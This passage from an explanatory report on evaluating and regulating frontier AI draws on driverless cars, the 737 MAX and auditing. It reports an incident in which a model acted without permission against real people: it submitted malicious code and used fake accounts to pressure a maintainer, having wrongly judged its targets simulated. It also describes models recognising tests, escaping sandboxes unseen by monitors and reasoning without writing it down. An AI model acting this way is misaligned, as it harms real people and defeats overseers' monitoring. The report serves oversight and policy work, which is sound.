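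Medicine has no real equivalent of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or odd replies from a tool can reveal that a scenario is a test. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with countermeasures to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

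Evaluation awareness reduces the number of test runs that are evidence about ordinary use. Suppose the model with 300 clean runs recognised 240 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 60 count, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/60, or 5 percent. At a million uses, the limit is 50,000 failures a day instead of 10,000.

### The July 2026 incident

A model may also behave badly because it mistakes a real situation for a test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious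 code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access and the model's cyber safeguards were off, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary customers' use.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

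Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because it showed that Mythos 5 can conclude on poor grounds that nothing real is at stake when real people are involved.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An improvement from training should carry over to real work, but one from awareness may not. To investigate, testers could run the same scenario at several levels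 of realism. If the attack rate rises as the test becomes harder to recognise, awareness is probably part of the explanation.

Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluations could resume. The new controls seem clearly right, but real attackers can use the open internet, so a test with restricted access may be easier for a model to recognise as a test and a less accurate measure of what attackers could do.

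### Harder to monitor and harder to measure

Testers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested because the suspicion appears in its written reasoning. This evidence is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

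In one experiment, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also recognise a test without writing anything that revealed it. Nobody could then tell whether all 300 clean runs in the example counted or only 60.

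In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent (0.36 × 0.45). The higher figure is more relevant if someone may have trained or persuaded the model not to refuse, and the lower one if the model will keep refusing. Testers have to specify in their plan which figure they will use. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI considers monitoring useful.

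Measuring ability is getting harder too, because models are becoming too capable for the existing tasks. METR compares models by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By November, METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks, and warned that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

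If a model solves nearly everything in a test, its score doesn't show whether the model is slightly better than the hardest task requires or far better. Longer tasks solve this for a while, but they take a lot of work to prepare. Timing three specialists on each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours would take 8,100 hours, or about four working years for one person, and the next model might solve nearly all of those tasks too.

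### Lacking an ability and containing one

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't do the dangerous thing. Supporting this claim takes strong elicitation but little else. If a model can't help plan a cyberattack, it hardly matters for that danger who uses it, whether its filters work or whether somebody steals it. Showing that safeguards contain an ability the model does have takes much more work, because the developer needs evidence about filters, monitoring, account checks and protection against theft, and about how attackers will adapt to them.

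In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. In spring 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks, and in September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical level. Developers can no longer honestly use that template for such models. Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability are likely to become unusable for other dangers too as models catch up with human experts in more fields, a trend that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes.

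Safeguards have improved but are far from complete. The British government's announcement of that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, notes that AISI's testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That would deter a casual user, but a skilled criminal group could spend that long.

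If anyone can download a model, containment is weaker still, because users can remove many safeguards. A developer can instead try to keep the model from gaining a dangerous capability by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but not necessarily after users trained the models further. A claim of inability for such a model therefore has to cover the modified versions users could make.

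### Building a safety case

When a claim depends on several safeguards, a list of test scores is not enough. A safety case explains why the scores together make the release acceptable. It divides the claim into parts and gives evidence for each. A good one also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would make the argument fail if true.

In the fraud example, the claim might be that fraud losses will not exceed a rate of $120 million a year if the model is released to customers for six months. The argument uses the same arithmetic as before, and each of its assumptions needs separate evidence.

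| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals make about 200 attempts a year | Police and bank records | The model places calls for them, so attempts rise |
| Fraudsters with the model's help succeed at most 8 percent of the time | Simulated calls to volunteers | Real employees are less wary than volunteers |
| At most a third of fraudsters get help | At most 17 of 100 testers got help | Somebody publishes a reliable way round the safeguard |
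| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Tests at several levels of realism | It refuses less often when a test is harder to recognise |
| Staff will notice a failure in time | A drill with planted fraudulent accounts | Criminals use a stolen copy that staff can't see |

Setting the argument out like this shows that more tests of the safeguard would not reveal a rise in attempts, so the developer would do better to watch the police records. It should also commit in advance to reopening the safety case if any of the doubts proves justified.

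Developers already publish much of the information a safety case needs. OpenAI's document for GPT-6.2, for example, has separate parts on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling. A safety case would have to connect these in an argument, so that a critic could point to any step that doesn't follow.

### Bias and false precision

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and had missed serious dangers as a result.

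Writing the defeaters before the tests gives some protection against this, since the developer can't then leave out the doubts that the results support. A regulator could also require a second team to write the best case against release, and judge it alongside the developer's case for release. This won't help much if the second team reports to the managers who want the release, or has less access to the model than the first team.

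Safety cases can also look more exact than they are. If each of the five parts in the table were 95 percent certain and independent of the others, the chance that all of them hold would be about 77 percent (0.95⁵). For most of the parts, the 95 percent would itself be a guess, because only the test with 100 people has a calculated error, and that error doesn't account for the difference between testers and criminals.

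A safety case doesn't need a single overall probability, however. It can include numbers where there are measurements and describe the remaining doubts in words. The 77 percent is still a useful warning that a long argument can be unreliable even when every step seems sound.

None of this deals with dangers that nobody has thought of, which Ziosi and colleagues count among the limits of safety cases. Releasing a model to a thousand users before a million can reveal some of those dangers while they are still small. This works for faults that show up early and cause repairable damage, but much less well for a stolen model or a rare catastrophe.

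## Driverless cars judged against human drivers

A driverless car's safety is easier to measure than that of most AI systems because the car does one job that people also do, and governments already count human drivers' crashes and estimate the miles they drive. Regulators can therefore require the car to drive at least as safely as a person, but they have to decide which human drivers to compare it with.

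### Which driver?

Before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Law Commissions, Britain's official advisers on law reform, consulted on three possible safety standards for driverless cars: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a careful and competent driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but their views differed beyond that, according to the British government's later consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

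The average driver is a fairly low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put the American death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. If these crashes never overlapped, and none would have happened to a sober, alert driver, the rate for such drivers would be roughly:

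1.09 × (1 − 0.535) ≈ 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles

The true figure is probably higher, since some of those crashes involved two of the factors and others would have happened anyway. But a car with a rate of 0.8 could still be safer than the average driver and less safe than a careful one.

The 2024 act set the careful and competent driver as its minimum standard. Some people told the government this was too low for a machine that never gets tired. The government kept the standard in its 2026 draft, arguing that nobody had defined a higher one that could be measured, and that a stricter rule would delay cars that could save lives. The argument about delay is reasonable if the first driverless cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

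Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers either, because nobody records how many miles they drive. People in the government's workshops described these drivers by their behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which the driver must be good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tests its software against a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers. The average driver is therefore the easiest to measure, but Britain considers that standard too low.

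### How many miles it takes

By the zero-failure rule from aviation, showing with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more deaths than the average driver takes:

3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22 percent chance (e^(−1.5)) of driving 275 million miles without a death. Estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

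*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using a statistical distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism applies to their estimates in the billions of miles, but the 275 million figure comes from a different formula. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects more broadly that nobody would build a driverless car without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the existing evidence. This approach could reduce the mileage needed, but a regulator would have to trust the earlier evidence, much of which comes from the developer.

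Injuries are far more common than deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. Researchers therefore use crashes with injuries as an earlier measure of safety and as a proxy for deaths.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had about 180 crashes that injured someone, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance, which makes its own figure 82 percent lower.

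Waymo's researchers based their estimate of the human crash rate on police crash records and mileage data for the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. Finally, they raised the rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

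Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74 percent, down from 82. Waymo also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a comparison that includes no such allowance. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is riskier, and none of the cities gets much snow.

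Waymo's advantage shrinks, and eventually reverses, when it is compared with safer drivers. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, Waymo would still have 64 percent fewer than the careful drivers. If they had only a tenth as many, Waymo would have 78 percent more. Few people could achieve a rate that low, however, because the count includes crashes that other drivers cause.

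The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, sorted the crash reports itself. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to Waymo's own result. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, the reduction was 68 percent. That reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4 percent more of these crashes than human drivers.

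This supports Waymo's analysis well, but it is not fully independent, because the mileage and most of the crash details came from Waymo. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. California's new rules should help. They require companies to report mileage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

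The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers covering the same distance would be involved in crashes causing about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo therefore reports deaths and serious injuries as one category. Its cars had about 3 crashes in that category, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

Deaths have probably fallen too, because speeding and drunk driving cause many of them and Waymo designs its cars to do neither. The company also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations test only the mistakes that people make. If driverless cars have a rare and unusually deadly failure of their own, it might not show up in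 the injury figures until it has killed someone.

### What the average missed

Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. On 18 May 2026, some Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Waymo limited its service, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

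Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). At about the same time, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

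Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The incident would not have changed Waymo's injury figures even if they had covered freeways, because there was no crash.

An average can hide a danger even when there are crashes. Suppose a car has Waymo's injury rate almost everywhere, but on one mile in a thousand it passes roadworks, where it is ten times as dangerous as an average driver:

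0.999 × 0.67 + 0.001 × 37.7 ≈ 0.71 injury crashes per million miles

That is still 81 percent below the human rate of 3.77, so the car would look excellent overall while putting road workers in serious danger. Cars in a fleet also run the same software, which may be why three of them made the same mistake. One person driving into a closure by accident doesn't make other drivers more likely to do it.

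The ban may put some passengers at greater risk, because they will now travel with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. But nobody had shown that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on freeways, and the corrections made since May had failed. The DMV also let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where the evidence for its cars' safety is strong.

### How the rules define safe enough

| Rules | What the car must achieve | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
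|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | At least the safety of a competent and careful human driver | A safety case that an authority reviews | Due early in 2027 unless too many countries object |
| Britain | The safety of careful and competent human drivers | Behaviour, judged against ten principles | Draft, due before Parliament in 2027 |
| United States (federal) | No performance standard for automated driving yet | Crash reports | Regulators are developing tests |
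| California | No "unreasonable risk" | Test miles and a permit | Adopted in April 2026 |

A United Nations vehicle forum approved its rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026 with support from China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version under which countries recognize each other's approvals will take effect at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object (United Nations, 2026). Under the rules, manufacturers must monitor and report how their cars perform once in use.

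The countries have agreed on the phrase "competent and careful" more than on how to test for it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the phrase as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no approach is preferred. One company might compare its car with a statistical model of good drivers and another with a list of good driving habits, so two cars could pass by meeting different standards.

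Britain considered setting a numerical safety target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but decided against it. Trials there are too small to produce convincing statistics, some police forces' records are unreliable, and crash figures are available only after the government has allowed a car on the road. These are good reasons not to make cars meet a target before they are allowed on the road, but they become weaker once a large fleet is in use. The act already requires a yearly report on how the cars perform.

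The draft British principles would also cover some problems that an average can hide. Under them, cars should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond safely to the emergency services, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A car that kept driving into construction zones could therefore fail despite an excellent crash record.

American federal regulators have objected to similar behaviour but have not yet defined what would be acceptable. In a July 2026 letter, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told developers that a car that can't interact safely with first responders is a danger to the public. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the letter set no performance standard. NHTSA is now developing tests and standards for how the cars should behave, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous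 car mishaps in rulemaking push*. A bill in Congress would require manufacturers to make a safety case showing no unreasonable risk.

California uses the same phrase but doesn't define it, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). It does require an ordinary car to cover at least 100,000 miles in testing before it can carry the public without a driver. Even if nobody got hurt in those miles, they would show only that the car injures fewer than 30 people per million miles, which is about 40 times the national rate for human drivers. The requirement can screen out a very bad car, but the DMV has to use its judgement to decide on a plausible one.

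### What carries over to general-purpose models

Developers could compare a model with human programmers or clerks in much the same way if somebody has counted how often people make the same mistakes. No such count exists for most catastrophic harms. Kalra and Paddock could calculate a human death rate because 32,719 people died on American roads in one year. Nobody has a comparable figure for engineered epidemics, and there is no human rate for an AI system escaping control.

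It is also less clear what the equivalent of injury crashes would be for other AI risks. Injury crashes are useful because they are common and have many of the same causes as fatal ones. Minor cyberattacks may give a similar early warning of major ones, but nobody knows which small failures, if any, would predict a loss of control over an AI system.

Publishing the amount of use would help with AI models as much as with cars. If a developer reports ten incidents but not how many tasks its model carried out, outsiders can count the failures but can't calculate a rate. IIHS had the same problem with Waymo's competitors.

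Regulators could also follow California's example and restrict one use while allowing others. For example, they might let a model write software but not run a power grid. This would be harder to enforce than a freeway ban, because a car's location is easy to check, while a model's customers can put it to a new use without telling anyone.

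## Who decides whether the criterion is met

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits they need. No American agency licenses frontier AI models this way, so developers usually decide whether their own models are safe enough, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The developer could share that decision with others, or lose it to them.

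| Judge | Expertise | Access to the model | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Complete | None | Complete, but using it costs the developer money |
| Paid auditor | Good in some areas | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | None, unless a law requires the auditor's approval |
| Industry body | Good, mostly from its members | Whatever members agree to | Depends on its board and funding | Only over members, unless a law backs it |
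| Government tester | Strong on weapons and secret intelligence, thinner on models | Often voluntary | Fairly strong, though politicians may interfere | None |
| Licensing agency | Has to compete with the labs for staff | Can demand it | Fairly strong, with the same caveat | Complete |

The people who know most about a model tend to work for its developer, or did until recently. This has made it hard to staff the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

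CAISI also relies on agreements with developers for its access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to testing in 2024. Outsiders may find it hard to check the government's work. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House would show its framework for vetting models only to selected companies. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone who wants a weapon, but keeping the criteria secret also prevents the public from checking whether a model has met them.

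### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator has full power to refuse approval but leaves most of the judging to the manufacturer. The FAA has never checked every part of an airliner itself. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to approve work on its behalf, and they reported to the FAA. Under a 2005 rule, it began to authorise whole companies instead. Boeing received this authorisation in 2009, after which the engineers reported to Boeing's managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to do this work, overseen by an FAA office of 40 to 50 people.

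The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down when a sensor showed the aircraft at too steep an angle to the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

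Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem within about one second and start correcting it within about three more. Aviation rules don't allow a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out MCAS relying on one sensor.

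Boeing had evidence against the assumption about pilots. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to a later investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. The National Transportation Safety Board found that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions, it moved the tail but did not simulate a broken sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and other alerts. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

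On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. One sensor had given a false reading, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure for switching off the motor that moves the tail. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

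On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll from two 737 MAX crashes to 346. Its pilots had switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust it by hand. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and many other countries had done so.

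Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor and a badly calibrated replacement part. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for its staff to assess the whole system. The House committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and what it called "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated engineers who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

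A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each engineer whom a company chooses for this work, and bars companies from interfering with these engineers. The FAA also may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. In the repaired MAX, MCAS compares readings from both sensors, and pilots can always overpower it. But in February 2024, an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing managers could still retaliate against the engineers, for example through their salaries.

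### The defence of delegation

The FAA could not easily have done the work itself. In March 2019 its acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Even with the money, the FAA would have had to hire many of these employees from the companies it regulates, and their knowledge would have become outdated once they stopped designing aircraft. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the government should keep delegation but improve it. Flying also became much safer during the decades when manufacturers' engineers did most of the checking.

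These are strong arguments for letting manufacturers run tests and calculations, but weaker ones for letting them decide how dangerous a failure would be. The hazard rating determined how much scrutiny MCAS received, so an error in it weakened all the later checks. A few well-informed FAA engineers could have questioned the rating without repeating Boeing's other work, but they would have needed to know the design had changed.

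An AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way. A developer might run thousands of tests, while the regulator checked the assumptions behind them, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and how skilled they would be. The developer would also have to report any change that could affect those assumptions. The regulator would need far fewer people than if it repeated every test, but they would have to know enough to argue with the developer's best engineers.

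### What the labs propose

In the summer of 2026, the leaders of three rival labs published plans for regulating frontier AI. All three want outsiders to test models before release and want the United States to take the lead, as Constantin reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). They disagree mainly about who should be able to stop a release.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for an agency like the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. These testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. After the tests, the government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the risk was unacceptable.

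The company's more detailed version (Anthropic, 2026) is narrower. It would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It also lists ways to limit the agency's power. One is to require the agency to ask a court to block a model. Another is to let it act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the risk is significant, and never on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials. But if the developer and the evaluator both underestimated a danger, as Boeing did, the agency might recognise the mistake and still have no grounds to act.

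Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokers it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that industry provide most of the money but that independent experts sit on the board. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The body could then also block models, but Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were effective.

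OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

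Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI's capacity would limit how strong this requirement could be. Suppose five developers each release a major model every three months, and CAISI has one team that needs 30 days to evaluate each model. The team can finish about 12 of the 20 evaluations a year, so about eight models can be released without one. The deadline does protect companies from indefinite delays, but a fairer rule might extend it when early results look dangerous or when the developer was slow to provide access.

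In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside tests by the developer and by independent assessors. It also proposed that legislators create powers in advance for dangers that private companies should not handle alone. These powers would start with demanding more information or safeguards and could extend to restricting computing power.

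| Proposal | Who would test | Required by law? | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Yes | The government could block or reverse it |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body working with federal agencies | Not at first | None at first, but models would later have to pass |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI is ready | None |
| Microsoft | Government, independent assessors and the developer | Yes, for government tests of the most advanced models | Graduated restrictions |

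None of the four proposals states how much risk is too much. Anthropic would act on a "significant risk" of catastrophe, and Hassabis leaves the tests to the new body. Even a judge with full power to block a model would need a criterion. If none existed, the judge would have to invent one after the model was finished, while an impatient company waited for a decision.

### A standards body without the government

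Hassabis's plan won support quickly. Kahn notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" and that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The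 new body would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unknown.

The loss of federal oversight matters because much of FINRA's power comes from the law. A broker who deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a business, and the SEC can overrule FINRA's decisions. An AI company that disliked a verdict from the Standards Authority could presumably resign and release its model anyway. Customers and insurers might punish it, but a company with a much better model than its rivals could probably withstand that.

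Even with the law behind it, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement who says its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring cases over investments, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it is still surprising that FINRA didn't use the new power at all that year, since it presumably wanted to.

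### What an audit needs

Most of these plans rely on auditors, and companies may have to find some soon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing risk. Between 62 and 87 percent, depending on the danger, agreed that outside audits before release would help. But Uuk and colleagues told them to assume the difficult parts, namely that companies would carry out each measure well and that competent regulators would oversee it.

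An auditor needs access to more than the public version of a model. To judge whether a safeguard works, it may need to test the model without that safeguard, read incident records and interview staff in private. Developers worry about leaks, with some reason, because an auditor that works for several labs would be an attractive target for spies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

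Auditors also need an agreed standard. OpenAI proposes that an independent auditor check each year whether a developer has complied with safety requirements, including its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found the existing frameworks weak, so a company could pass such an audit without being very safe. Khan adds that the audit would not test whether the company had withheld too much from its public reports.

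An auditor's pay should not depend on the verdict. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. A developer can also influence the result by choosing the auditor. Suppose each of five auditors would wrongly pass a dangerous model one time in five, independently of the others. A developer that could try all five and publish only the best verdict would get a pass about two-thirds of the time:

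1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If an agency picked one of the five evaluators at random, the chance of getting any particular one would be only 20 percent. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases and paying them from a common fund. A rule against applying to several inspectors, as in European lift law, would be cheaper.

Legal liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it is hard to set at the right level. An auditor who can never be sued loses little by approving a bad model, while one who is liable for the whole cost of a catastrophe could not pay it, and may refuse the work or be unable to buy insurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed so that victims still have someone to sue. OpenAI opposes blanket immunity for developers, and Anthropic says that compliance with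 federal rules should not by itself protect a company from claims under other laws. Neither company explains how a court should divide the blame between a developer and an auditor when both missed the same danger.

### Levels of assurance

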